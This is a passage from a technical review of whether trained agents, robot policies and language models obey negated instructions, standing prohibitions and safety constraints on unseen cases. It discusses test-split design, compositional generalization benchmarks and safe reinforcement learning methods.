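The grid agents' success with 20 objects, or even six, seems to contradict the 60% that Hill and colleagues got with 40. León and colleagues attribute the conflict to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on others. They think an overfitted agent stops treating the negation sign as separate and treats it as part of the object's name, so that "copper ~" becomes a single word for every training object except copper. The agent has again memorized a list, but on this account it first handles "not" correctly and loses the ability later, even as its training reward keeps rising.

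If so, stopping training early enough would fix the problem. The researchers regularly tested each agent on the validation objects and kept the version that scored highest. They then compared this with training a ResNet on 20 objects until it stopped improving.

| New instructions | Reliable | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, no validation set | 3.08 | 1.34 |
| Negated, no validation set | 1.18 | 1.61 |
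| Positive, with validation set | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Negated, with validation set | 3.09 | 1.26 |

Without validation, the agent did better when the negated instruction was false, the same inversion seen in the 3D room. Early stopping reversed this but barely changed the results for positive instructions, so an ordinary check on new positive instructions would not have revealed the problem.

This makes it plausible that a validation set would have improved Hill and colleagues' results, but doesn't prove it, because León and colleagues never reran the 3D room. Their Minecraft-like world also makes negation easier in one respect, because the instruction contains a picture of the object and the agent can compare two pictures instead of connecting a word to a thing. Five training runs per network is not many when they differ this much. The grid-matched network's 2.20 with six objects has a standard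 deviation of 1.30, so the network may have learned rather little in some of those runs.

Validation kept the version with the highest reward, but the Atari network was chosen the same way and still ignored its instructions. Choosing the version with the widest gap between reliable and deceptive instructions would presumably work better. Either way, the developer needs a set of prohibitions that the agent never trains on, and a correct reward for each.

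### A ban that stays in force

In both studies, "not x" meant "get something other than x", which is a goal. The trial ended once the agent reached the other object, so the agent never had to obey the prohibition while doing a separate task. The rule about the blue door is a standing ban, which the robot has to obey while it fetches cups.

León, Shanahan and Belardinelli took this up in a sequel, *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (2021). They trained agents on instructions of the form "avoid c until you reach p", where reaching p earned +1 and each step onto c earned −1. They used 20 objects for training and 20 new ones for testing. They compared eight networks, which differed in how a central module related the parts of the scene to one another and in whether they had a design they call *latent-goal*. In that design, one stream of the network processes the scene without access to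 the instruction. A second stream receives both the scene and the instruction, but its output must pass through a narrow layer of 16 units before the agent chooses an action.

In the test, the reward always enforced the true ban, while the instruction stated the ban correctly, omitted it, or reversed it by telling the agent to move through c. A random walker scores 12.5.

| Central module | Ban stated | Ban left out | Ban reversed |
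|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layer | 44.6 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Simple layer, latent goal | 70.6 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention | 55.8 | 16.9 | 10.8 |
| Attention, latent goal | 43.8 | 19.9 | 15.0 |
| PrediNet | 17.5 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| PrediNet, latent goal | 43.6 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| Relation network | 14.0 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Relation network, latent goal | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.6 |

Five of the networks scored at least twice as high on objects they had never seen when the ban was stated as when it wasn't. This answers the objection that agents had only ever learned a kind of goal, because it shows that a network can learn a standing prohibition and extend it to new objects. The other three gained little or nothing from a true statement of the ban, but a reversed statement lowered their scores, so the instruction still affected them.

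The latent-goal design overcame the failure of PrediNet, a module built to pick out relations between pairs of objects. It also raised the simple layer's score but lowered the attention module's, so these results don't provide a general recipe. Overall performance also doesn't show which networks follow a prohibition. On the largest maps in the general test with new instructions, standard PrediNet scored 38.0 and the simple layer 37.8, but only the simple layer used the prohibition properly.

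Five networks behaved differently because of a new ban, but these scores measure reward, not how often the networks stepped on the forbidden object. An agent could break the ban on the way, incur the penalty and still complete its instruction. León and colleagues say they were not aiming for strict safety guarantees.

Later agents that follow logical formulas typically build their goal embeddings from a fixed vocabulary of propositions instead, according to *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026). A new formula rearranges symbols the agent already knows, and the user has no symbol for anything outside the vocabulary. *PlatoLTL* loosens this restriction by giving each type of proposition a small network that turns numbers, such as a position, into an embedding. A user could then forbid a robot arm from carrying a cube to coordinates that never came up in training. This is probably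 easier than handling a new word, since neighboring coordinates usually call for similar behavior.

### "Not" in newer models

Current language models have read the word "not" in a vast number of contexts, but they still often give the same answer when it is added to a prompt. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), most models were nearly perfect on positive prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. Adding the negation consistently shifted their preferences in the right direction, but often not by enough to change the answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated the original answer in 37–71% of cases, for instance by replying "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They traced the models' handling of negation to components that suppress the original answer and promote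 a favored alternative such as "Paris".

Answering a negated question differs from obeying a prohibition. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) separates understanding a negative instruction from complying with it, and describes compliance as comparatively little studied. Models also vary widely in how they respond to negation. In one scenario from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a soldier is ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. Simple negation in the prompt raised US commercial models' endorsement of firing from 50% to 88% and lowered that of Chinese models from 48% to 25%. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 90% on the plainly stated, arbitrary norms of *NormGym*.

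Robots that run on such models have done much worse. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three policies that turn camera images and a written command into movements. All three were built on pretrained vision-language models, and the researchers fine-tuned them only on positive commands. In simulation, the policies carried out 68–93% of positive commands and 1–15% of negated ones. On a physical arm, the strongest policy succeeded in 229 of 250 positive trials and 31 of 250 negated ones.

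The microwave task shows the failure most clearly. When asked to put the ceramic bowl in the microwave, the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and with the stainless-steel bowl it succeeded in all 25. When told to put in a bowl "except the stainless-steel bowl", it failed in all 50, though choosing at random would have succeeded about half the time. It apparently went by the object the command mentioned, like Hill and colleagues' agent with six names, but more consistently. The cause may be different, though, because that agent had practiced "not" with a few objects, whereas the word had never mattered in these policies' robot training. A policy designed to preserve more of the language model's knowledge still followed only 8% of negated commands.

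Further training with demonstrations of negated commands raised success on them to 69–89%. NegaAlign, a training method that needs no such demonstrations, reached 58–88% in simulation and 89% on the physical arm. Both methods trained on the same negated commands that the test used, so neither result shows what the robot would do with a new one. NegaAlign moves the network's representation of "the drink that is not red" toward its representation of "the drink that is green". A network could achieve this by learning the list that Hill and colleagues suspected, of which object to take for each phrase. That list wouldn't help if the drink on the table were blue.

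Li, Sun and colleagues also tried a remedy that involved no training on the test commands. They used a small vision-language model to rewrite each command in positive terms, based on the scene, before passing it to the strongest policy. Success on negated commands rose from 3% to 56%, but success on positive ones fell from 93% to 72%. Some of the failures came from the rewriting. For example, the model changed "place any food except the chips on the plate" to "place any food on the plate", so the policy never received the instruction to exclude the chips.

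## Which test splits show whether a rule was understood?

A robot could have passed Li, Sun and colleagues' test as easily by memorizing a list as by learning the rule. A test's ability to distinguish the two depends on the *split*, meaning how the tester divides rules and scenes between training and testing.

### What the test withholds

The table orders seven kinds of split by what they withhold, using the household robot as the example.

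| Withheld from training | Example | Shortcut it can expose | Shortcut it lets pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts | A known rule about the blue door, in a new home | Remembered routes and positions | A stored response for each rule |
| Wordings | "Stay out of the blue room" after practice with "do not enter" | Reliance on exact phrases | Avoiding whatever room a rule names |
| Arguments for a known operator | "Do not enter the nursery", after practice with "clean the nursery" | A separate list for each prohibition | Preferring rooms that earlier prohibitions allowed |
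| Pairings of other known parts | "Clean quietly", after practice with each word in other commands | Treating a familiar phrase as one unit | Swapping parts that behaved alike in training |
| Longer combinations | Three conditions after practice with one or two | Templates of a fixed length | A cue that works at every length, such as the door's position |
| Numerical values | At most four entries a day, after practice with two and six | A separate response for each number | Copying the nearest practiced number, if the test tolerates small errors |
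| Operators | "Guard the door", with no practice of "guard" | None that training could have prevented | Not a test of composition |

A *compositional split* tests new combinations of parts that each occurred in training, so it excludes rules with new operators. If "guard" never occurred in a robot's training, that training doesn't determine whether the word means locking the door or standing in front of it, and a failure shows only that the robot lacked information. A language model may have learned the word in pretraining, but then its success reflects pretraining.

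A split can withhold most of the data without being demanding. SCAN, a 2018 set of written navigation commands that networks translate into action sequences, has a random split that can withhold up to 99% of the examples. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) suggests that even this split tests only a weak form of generalization. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) describes SCAN's harder splits, which withhold particular combinations of words. In one, the network is trained on "jump" and must then translate "jump twice". In another, it must translate "jump around right" after training on commands such as "jump around left" and "walk right".

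*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested longer combinations with puzzles about moving, rotating and recoloring shapes. The examples in each puzzle showed single changes and pairs of changes, and the question required three at once. A 5.7-million-parameter network trained on many such puzzles beat general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, so practice at combining changes evidently mattered more here than model size.

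### Thirty rules and two ways to withhold them

Suppose a robot has two routes to its charger, each passing one object. The rules "touch the lamp" and "photograph the lamp" send it past the lamp, and "avoid the lamp" sends it the other way. With three operators (touch, photograph and avoid) and ten objects, there are 30 rules.

A tester who withholds 20% of the rules at random sets aside six. On average, two of the six contain "avoid", and in about one split in 15, none do. The tester could instead withhold "avoid" for four chosen objects, say the kettle, the vase, the fan and the clock. The robot still practices "avoid" with the other six objects, and it learns about the four through "touch" and "photograph".

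The table assumes that the robot does everything else perfectly and that the random draw contains exactly two "avoid" rules.

| Response to an unfamiliar "avoid" rule | Score on six random rules | Score on the four "avoid" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the other route | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses | 83% | 50% |
| Heads for the named object | 67% | 0% |

This robot breaks every new prohibition, but its score of 67% could be mistaken for decent but imperfect generalization. Reporting a separate score for each operator would help, although two "avoid" rules are very few to judge by. If the tester withholds 20% of the *trials* instead of 20% of the rules, all 30 rules will almost certainly occur in training, and the test will only measure how well the robot handles new layouts.

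A robot can also pass the targeted split without understanding the rule. If the "avoid" trials in training used only the six practiced objects, the robot may have learned to prefer those six whenever it hears "avoid". Told to avoid the kettle, with a kettle on one route and a lamp on the other, it would take the lamp route and get full marks. The tester can prevent this by putting the kettle and the vase in the same scene.

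A single game can also have both an easy and a hard split. In one game, an agent changes the color, shape or texture of an object and then has to pick the object that is unique in the feature that earns a reward. The agent did about as well on a random 20% of feature combinations withheld from training as it did in training, which didn't surprise the designers. The harder split tests for a shortcut that works in the easiest training levels, where the agent can pick the object it has just changed. In the hard test, the change always leaves a different object unique, so the shortcut always fails. Agents trained with explanations of the outcomes did much better on both splits than agents trained without them.

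### What makes a test valid

A failure on new rules counts as misreading them only if every part of those rules occurred in training. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write this condition as

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train.

C is the set of combinations, P the set of basic parts and R the set of ways to combine them. Training and test share no combinations, but every part and every way of combining parts in the test also occurs in training.

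The condition is harder to check for positions and speeds, which don't come as a list of parts. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *AnyGoal* with world models, networks that predict the result of an action. They checked that at least 95% of the test values for each factor fell in a region common in training, and measured how often the full combinations did too. One model, trained on recordings of an agent pushing a block, performed poorly when the task was to avoid the block, although the positions and movements were individually familiar.

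The agent must also be able to perform the behavior the rule requires. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, studied networks that infer a small artificial language from worked examples. In training, no answer was longer than eight symbols. Given the first eight symbols of a longer answer, the networks stopped there at least 98% of the time. They could hardly ever produce a longer answer even when it was among the worked examples they were given, so their failure on long answers is weak evidence about whether they had grasped the rules. Testers can check whether an agent is able to perform a behavior by giving it a familiar rule that requires the same behavior.

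Finally, the rule and the suspected shortcut must predict different actions. If the forbidden door is last in all of a hundred new homes, testing the robot there can't show whether it follows the rule or just avoids the last door.

### Counterfactual pairs and scores below chance

A *counterfactual pair* is two trials that differ only in the rule or only in the scene. León and colleagues' reliable and deceptive instructions were a variant of this. If the robot's route differs systematically between "touch the lamp" and "avoid the lamp" in an identical scene, only the rule can explain the difference.

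Scoring the two trials together reveals more than scoring them separately.

| Agent | Trials correct | Pairs with both trials correct |
|---|---|---|
| Honors the rule | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the rule and always takes the same route in a given scene | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| Does the opposite of what the rule says | 0% | 0% |

Changing the scene tests whether the agent applies the rule to the objects present. If "the small circle" means the smaller of two circles, adding an even smaller one should change the target. A good test also includes changes that should make no difference, such as repainting a wall, because an agent that reacts to any change would also behave differently when the smaller circle is added.

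In a two-choice test, a score near 50% has many possible explanations. The agent may be guessing, it may not see the objects properly, or it may obey some rules and reverse others. A score well below 50% rules out pure guessing, because the agent can only be wrong so consistently if it picks up information about the right answer and uses it the wrong way. Suppose an agent gets 40% of 500 independent trials right. The standard error for guessing is

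√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

so the score is (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.022 ≈ 4.5 standard errors below chance. A guessing agent would do that badly only a few times in a million.

The calculation makes the strong assumption that trials are independent. If the 500 trials are split evenly among only four rules, a quirk in how the network processes one rule affects 125 trials. The calculation also covers only one training run.

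### Measuring how new the combinations are

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to measure how demanding a split is. They call the parts *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. A good split has atoms in similar proportions in training and test, and compounds in very different ones. To compare the proportions, they use

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

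where p_k is the share of item k in training and q_k its share in the test. C is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − C, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds.

The small α makes it more important whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does. Suppose half the test is "avoid the lamp" and half is "avoid the kettle". If training contains only the lamp rule, the compound divergence is

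1 − (1^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 + 0^0.1 × 0.5^0.9) ≈ 0.46.

If the kettle rule makes up 1% of training, the divergence falls to 0.13. With α = 0.5, it would have fallen only from 0.29 to 0.23.

The targeted split of the 30 rules also has a weakness by this measure. If each whole rule counts as a compound, the compound divergence is at its maximum of 1, because no test rule occurs in training. But the atom divergence is about 0.48, and Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02. The test contains only one operator and four objects, so a low score might partly reflect how often the robot had practiced those words. A better split withholds "avoid" for four objects, "touch" for three others and "photograph" for the remaining three. The compound divergence is still 1, but the atom divergence drops to 0.003, and the tester can still report the four "avoid" rules separately.

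Keysers and colleagues applied the method to SCAN and to their own CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that networks translate into database queries. Three types of network scored 97–99% on random splits of CFQ, but 15–19% on splits with the greatest compound divergence the researchers could achieve, about 0.7. On SCAN, the scores fell from about 100% to 1–6%. Compound divergence predicted accuracy much better than the difference in length between training and test examples did. The most common error on one of the hard CFQ splits was to drop part of the question, such as the word "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer. A robot that drops a condition from a norm could easily break that norm.

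Larger pretrained models do much better on CFQ. Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which averaged 79–84% on the hard CFQ splits but only 12–23% on a SCAN split with longer action sequences than in training. Models trained by imitation gave wrong answers containing more fragments common in the training data than models trained with reward did. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that language models can solve SCAN from a few examples if the prompt has them first break each command into simpler ones, so the prompt accounts for part of their success. Results on these splits are also harder to interpret for pretrained models in general, because a tester can keep a combination out of fine-tuning but usually can't tell whether it occurred in the pretraining data.

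### Reaching the target in the wrong manner

SCAN's commands always mean the same thing because there is no world for them to refer to. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, which adds a simple world. A network sees a grid of colored shapes and a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously", and has to write out the full sequence of actions. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations instead of from reward. gSCAN's adverbs resemble norms, because "cautiously" means looking both ways before crossing each grid line, which restricts how the agent travels without changing where it should go.

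The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct for the original network and for a transformer that Qiu, Hu and colleagues trained a year later (*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, 2021).

| Withheld from training | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random grids only | 97.7 | 99.95 |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 99.3 |
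| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| "Push" with squares of size 3 | 92.5 | 99.98 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Action sequences longer than 15 steps | 2.1 | Not tested |

The original network's 35% on "small" probably doesn't reflect a partial grasp of the word. When the command also named the circle's color, accuracy was 53%, and such scenes always contained two circles of that color, so the network was apparently picking one of them at random. When told to go to "the red square", it succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for choosing any object at random. Red squares had been in the background throughout training but had never been a target, and the network seems to have learned to avoid them.

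The network fails on south-west targets mostly because it can't navigate to them. Ruis and colleagues found that it focused on the correct grid cell and walked all the way west or south, but then didn't turn. No training sequence had required that combination of turns.

The high scores on "push" don't prove much either. Ruis and colleagues wanted to see whether the network could infer from pulling squares of size 3 that they are heavy and need two pushes per cell. But circles and cylinders of size 3 also needed two pushes in training, so a network that learned "push anything of size 3 twice" would pass without having learned anything about weight.

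The adverb splits are the most relevant to norms. Qiu and colleagues' agent ended on the correct square in 98% of the "cautiously" trials and 88% of the "while spinning" trials, but usually got there in the wrong manner. "Cautiously" was nearly new to the agent, which had seen only one example, although the original network scored just 4.6% even with 50. "While spinning" is the cleaner test because training contained 66,229 examples of the adverb and 68,700 of "pull", but none with both. Accuracy on both splits fell as the required sequences got longer, so some of the failure may come from difficulty producing long sequences.

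According to *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023), a later network with separate modules for perception, interaction, navigation and changes of manner did well on both adverb splits. Its designers had already divided the problem into the right parts by training each module on its own targets. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) goes further by having GPT-3 translate the command into logical facts and a logic program plan the actions. A smaller GPT-3 model made 17 errors in 1,000 random trials, all of them in translation. When the operators' meanings can be written down, this approach may be more dependable than relying on a network to infer them, but its success doesn't show what a network learns from examples.

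### Games that differ only in the manual

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) introduces a game called MESSENGER, in which the agent has to collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Twelve characters and objects, including a mage, a dog and a plane, can play these roles, and a written manual describes who plays which. The game includes counterfactual pairs, which look identical and differ only in the manual. In the test split, characters and objects play only roles they never had in training, so if the mage is the goal in a test game, it was never the goal in training.

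In the simplest stage, three motionless figures stand two steps from the agent, which has to walk to the right one. An existing design called txt2π won 98% of training games and 2.5% of test games. Hanjie and colleagues report that an agent moving at random wins 7.8%, but a better comparison is an agent that walks to a figure chosen at random, which would win about a third of the time. The 2.5% is far below that, which is what we would expect from an agent that goes by the roles each figure had in training, since the correct figure in a test game never had that role in training.

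The researchers' own design, EMMA, won 88% of training games and 85% of test games. It matches each figure to the sentence that describes it and replaces the figure with information from that sentence, so the rest of the network can respond to "goal" or "enemy" without relying on which figure has that role. In the hardest stage, where the agent must also tell figures apart by how they move, EMMA won only 10% of test games. But it had won only 22% in training, so it had never properly learned to play, and the low test score is weak evidence about how it handles new roles. A version that was told which sentence described which figure won 80%.

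A newer agent, from *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025), won every test game in the simplest stage and 35% in the hardest. Its results in the middle stage show why it helps to withhold one thing at a time. In training, one figure always chased the agent, one fled and one stood still. The agent won 97% of games with new roles when this pattern held, but 52% when the figures could move in any combination. Nguyen and Lee suspect that it had learned the fixed movement pattern and links such as "a dog is always a goal". An earlier method designed to break links between figures and roles won 76% in the same stage.

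### What a high score can't rule out

A finite test rules out only the shortcuts it was built to distinguish from the rule, and testers may not think of the one the agent uses. In *Baba is AI*, Jens (2023) criticizes benchmarks of this kind as ad hoc collections of tasks, which makes it hard to know whether they cover all the ways an agent might need to generalize. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also points to evidence that benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rank models in different orders.

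Willkomm and colleagues show that a model with a high overall score can still fail on particular kinds of rules and inputs. Their transformer answered 95.2% of new questions correctly across 200 unseen artificial languages. But 178 of those languages used a set of rule forms that had already occurred together in training, another 21 recombined familiar forms, and only one contained a new form. When the researchers introduced rules that return one of their inputs unchanged, a simple form absent from training, the transformer scored 0%. It also had trouble with some inputs of a familiar length. Given a worked example of a rule that swaps two phrases, it handled seven-symbol inputs correctly 74–78% of the time if one of the phrases was a single symbol, but only 36–51% of the time if both were longer.

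They argue that behavioral tests can show that a network fails to apply rules systematically but can't establish that it does apply them. To establish that, they would want to recover an explicit set of rules from the network's internal computations, which they did not attempt. Owners of household robots may not need this, since they care mainly about what the robot does. But an owner whose robot passes the "avoid" test on its two routes would still need another test before trusting it with "avoid the kettle unless it is boiling over".

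## Do agents trained to respect stated limits respect new ones?

"Avoid the kettle unless it is boiling over" restricts how the robot does its job without changing what the job is. Rules of this kind are the subject of *safe reinforcement learning*, in which an agent collects reward while keeping a second total, called cost, within a limit. It looks for a policy π that

maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h,

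where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost and h the limit. Some of these agents receive the constraint as an input, in the form of a sentence, a number or a formula, and researchers have tested them on inputs that never came up in training. But a new input isn't always a new rule. It may be an old rule in new words, so the results mean little until we know what exactly changed between training and test.

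### New wordings for familiar rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark called HazardWorld. In its grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map with patches of lava, water and grass, and receives a sentence describing what to avoid. *Budgetary* constraints limit how often the agent may step on one kind of terrain. *Relational* constraints set a minimum distance from a kind of terrain. *Sequential* constraints make one terrain dangerous after the agent has touched another, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

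Crowd workers wrote the sentences. For a budgetary constraint, each worker saw a dangerous terrain and a number from 0 to 5, and had to explain the situation to a friend. The researchers collected 984 usable sentences of all three types, and used 787 for training and 197 for testing. The test sentences were new wordings of the same underlying constraints, which is the second-mildest kind of split in the earlier table. Three terrains and six budgets make only 18 budgetary rules, so an agent that learned to sort sentences into 18 categories could handle every new budgetary sentence.

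The main test also changed the rewards. The key was worth 3 points in training and −3 in the test, so the agent had to learn a new task while still respecting the constraints.

Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts. One, the *constraint interpreter*, takes the sentence and the agent's view of the map and produces a mask, which is a grid of zeros and ones marking the dangerous squares, and a threshold, which is the number of visits allowed. If the sentence allows two steps on lava, the interpreter should mark the lava squares and output 2. A second grid shows, on each marked square, the visits so far minus the threshold. In this example, the value starts at −2 and becomes positive once the agent exceeds the limit. For sequential constraints, the interpreter also tracks where the agent has been, so it can start marking water after the agent steps on grass.

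The policy network receives these grids along with the view. The researchers trained the interpreter first, using correct masks as labels, and then trained the policy with the interpreter's predictions as its cost signal. For the new rewards, they trained the policy further but left the interpreter unchanged and gave the agent no true cost signal.

This agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. One comparison agent received the same sentence and view but had no separate interpreter. It broke more constraints, but in most cases it also earned little reward, so it may not have learned the task well enough for its violations to show how it read the sentences. In a separate test with correct masks and thresholds, taking the mask away from the policy raised violations by two-thirds, though from a level close to zero. Yang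 and colleagues give no error bars for any of these results.

One of their tests does go beyond new wording. They trained the policy with one constraint at a time, then imposed several at once by adding the masks together. The agent again did better than the baselines on both reward and violations, with no further training. Adding masks works for "avoid lava and avoid grass", but the designers supplied that operation, so the network did not have to learn it. Adding masks would give the wrong answer for "avoid grass unless you are carrying the key", because the second condition removes squares from the mask.

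A test of new budgetary rules would be easy to build from the same materials. The tester could use a compositional split, withholding from training every sentence that allows three steps on lava while keeping the other lava budgets and the sentences that allow three steps on water or grass.

### Judging violations by similarity

Two methods from 2024 replaced the hand-labeled masks with language models. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 shorten each constraint to its essentials. A smaller model then turned the shortened constraint and a description of the agent's current situation into embeddings. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was above a threshold, the system counted a violation.

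This works because "do not step on lava" resembles "the agent is on lava". The word "not" has little effect on embeddings, which is a drawback in a conditioned agent but helps here. The same method would fail with an obligation such as "stay on the grass", which would appear violated whenever the agent was standing on grass, unless GPT-3.5 had first turned it into a prohibition.

Shortening the constraints helped. On a map with one winding safe path through lava, the agent committed 3.2 violations per episode with shortening and 6.8 without it. But each task had only 20 constraints, and the main experiments held none out of training.

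Lou and colleagues also replaced the pretrained embedding model with a much simpler network, which could not predict violations. When they trained the agent on correct costs instead, the network worked very well as the policy's source of information about the constraint. To succeed with 20 familiar constraints, a policy only has to tell them apart, and it could do that if they were numbered from 1 to 20.

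Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, compared the sentence stating a constraint with the agent's whole history instead of its current situation. They wrote more than 200 constraints, some of which require arithmetic. In one, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and must not die. They trained one network to embed histories and another to embed sentences, so that a history's embedding lies close to those of the constraints it violates. The detector caught 98% of violations, and about 19% of its alarms were false.

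The researchers used this detector to train agents in a version of HazardWorld's grid. With one standard algorithm, the agent trained on the detector's predicted costs violated its constraint in 28% of episodes, compared with 61% when it trained on the true costs and 88% for an agent that ignored constraints. The true cost arrived only at the moment of violation, which also ended the episode, while the detector spread smaller costs over the steps leading up to it. When the researchers removed those early warnings, the violation rate rose to 56%, so most of the improvement over true costs came from more frequent feedback rather than a better reading of the constraints.

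Dong and colleagues randomly withheld 20% of the pairs of histories and sentences, so the same constraint could appear in both training and test with different histories. Their transfer test kept the familiar constraint of avoiding lava but used a new environment, in which a wall of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its reward. They trained a policy there using the old detector unchanged, and the policy's violation rate was comparable to that of one trained on true costs.

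### Limits between and beyond those in training

Numerical limits look like an easier case, because a limit of 30 probably calls for behavior between what limits of 20 and 40 call for. The agent in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns from recordings of other agents. At each step, a transformer receives the reward the agent should still collect, the cost it may still incur, and the recent states and actions, and predicts the next action. If the limit is 10 and the agent incurs a cost of 3, the next cost input is 7.

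Adding the limit to the input was not enough to make an agent respect it. A standard transformer given the limit as input exceeded it in all five simulated robot tasks, averaging 4.4 times the limit. The constrained decision transformer stayed within the limit in all five tasks, averaging 0.72 times the limit.

Part of the difference comes from how the two handle impossible requests. Suppose a user asks for a reward of 90 at a cost of at most 10, but the best recording within that cost earned 70. The agent must either miss the reward target or break the limit, and ordinary recordings don't show which to choose. The researchers copied the recording that earned 70 and relabeled it as the correct response to the request for 90. These examples taught the agent to put the limit ahead of the reward, which is the kind of priority a norm needs over the task. Without them, the average cost rose from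 0.72 times the limit to 1.54 times.

Some of the excess cost came from how the agent chose its actions, not from misjudging the limit. When the researchers made their own agent choose a single fixed action instead of sampling from a range of likely ones, its average cost rose to 4.55 times the limit, mostly because of one task in which a car has to drive fast between two boundaries.

A cloning baseline, which imitates the recordings with the limit attached to the state, adapted somewhat to limits within the range of the recordings. When the limit was above the highest cost in the recordings, the baseline's actual costs rose sharply in the car task and its reward dropped in the others. The constrained decision transformer's costs leveled off instead.

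Leveling off is a safe response, but it doesn't show that the agent interpreted the larger number correctly. Suppose the recordings contain costs up to 50 and the user sets a limit of 80. An agent that treats 80 as if it were 50 stays well within the limit. But if the lowest cost in the recordings is 10 and the user sets a limit of 5, an agent that treats 5 as if it were 10 breaks the limit. Anyone tightening a limit needs evidence about the second case, but this experiment tested extrapolation only to looser limits.

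The agent in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* collected its experience under three limits, 20, 40 and 60, and the researchers tested it on limits from 10 to 70. Its value functions use the two-stream design of Schaul and colleagues, with the limit in place of the goal:

Q(s, a, h) = ψ(s, a) · z(h).

The researchers used these value functions to work out what a good policy would do under other limits, and trained the policy to imitate the result. So a "new" limit here is one under which the agent had gathered no experience, though the policy may have been trained for that limit on estimates. If z(h) is close to a polynomial and the limits are sampled evenly, the excess cost within the sampled range is at most a constant divided by N^β, where N is the number of limits sampled and β depends on the polynomial's degree.

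The table compares this method (CCPO) with two standard algorithms that receive the limit as part of the state. It shows the average cost above the limit across five simulated robot tasks.

| Agent | All tested limits | New limits only |
|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Limit added to state, SAC algorithm | 9.6 | 10.3 |
| Limit added to state, DDPG algorithm | 14.4 | 14.6 |

CCPO does far better than the standard agents, which had never properly learned to use the number that sets the limit. Their average excess across all limits is so close to their average across the new ones that they must have exceeded the practiced limits by nearly as much, so the newness of the limits was mostly not the problem. In one drone task, the DDPG agent did worse on the limits it had practiced, since its excess was slightly larger across all limits (19.6) than across the new ones (19.4). The averages also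 combine limits that lie between the practiced ones with limits outside them, so they don't show how well CCPO handles a limit of 10 in particular.

The researchers also tried blending agents that were each trained on a single limit. For a limit of 50, this means averaging the actions of an agent trained at 40 and one trained at 60. This can fail because the right action for 50 may not be halfway between the right actions for 40 and 60. In another drone task, one version of this approach exceeded new limits by an average of 60.

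### A whole formula or one subgoal at a time

Formulas in linear temporal logic can express much more than a cost limit. Suppose the robot has to fetch a cup at some point, and must stay out of the blue room until it reaches the charger:

F cup ∧ (¬blue U charger).

The new operator, F, means "eventually". LTL2Action (2021) gives the policy the whole formula and updates the formula as the robot acts. Once the robot has the cup, the first part is complete and only ¬blue U charger remains. If the robot enters the blue room before charging, the formula becomes false and the robot has failed. A neural network turns the structure of the remaining formula into an embedding, which the policy receives along with its observations. A drawback, as Jackermeier and colleagues point out, is that the policy has to learn what "until" and the other temporal operators mean. A formula with an unfamiliar structure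 may produce an embedding unlike any in training.

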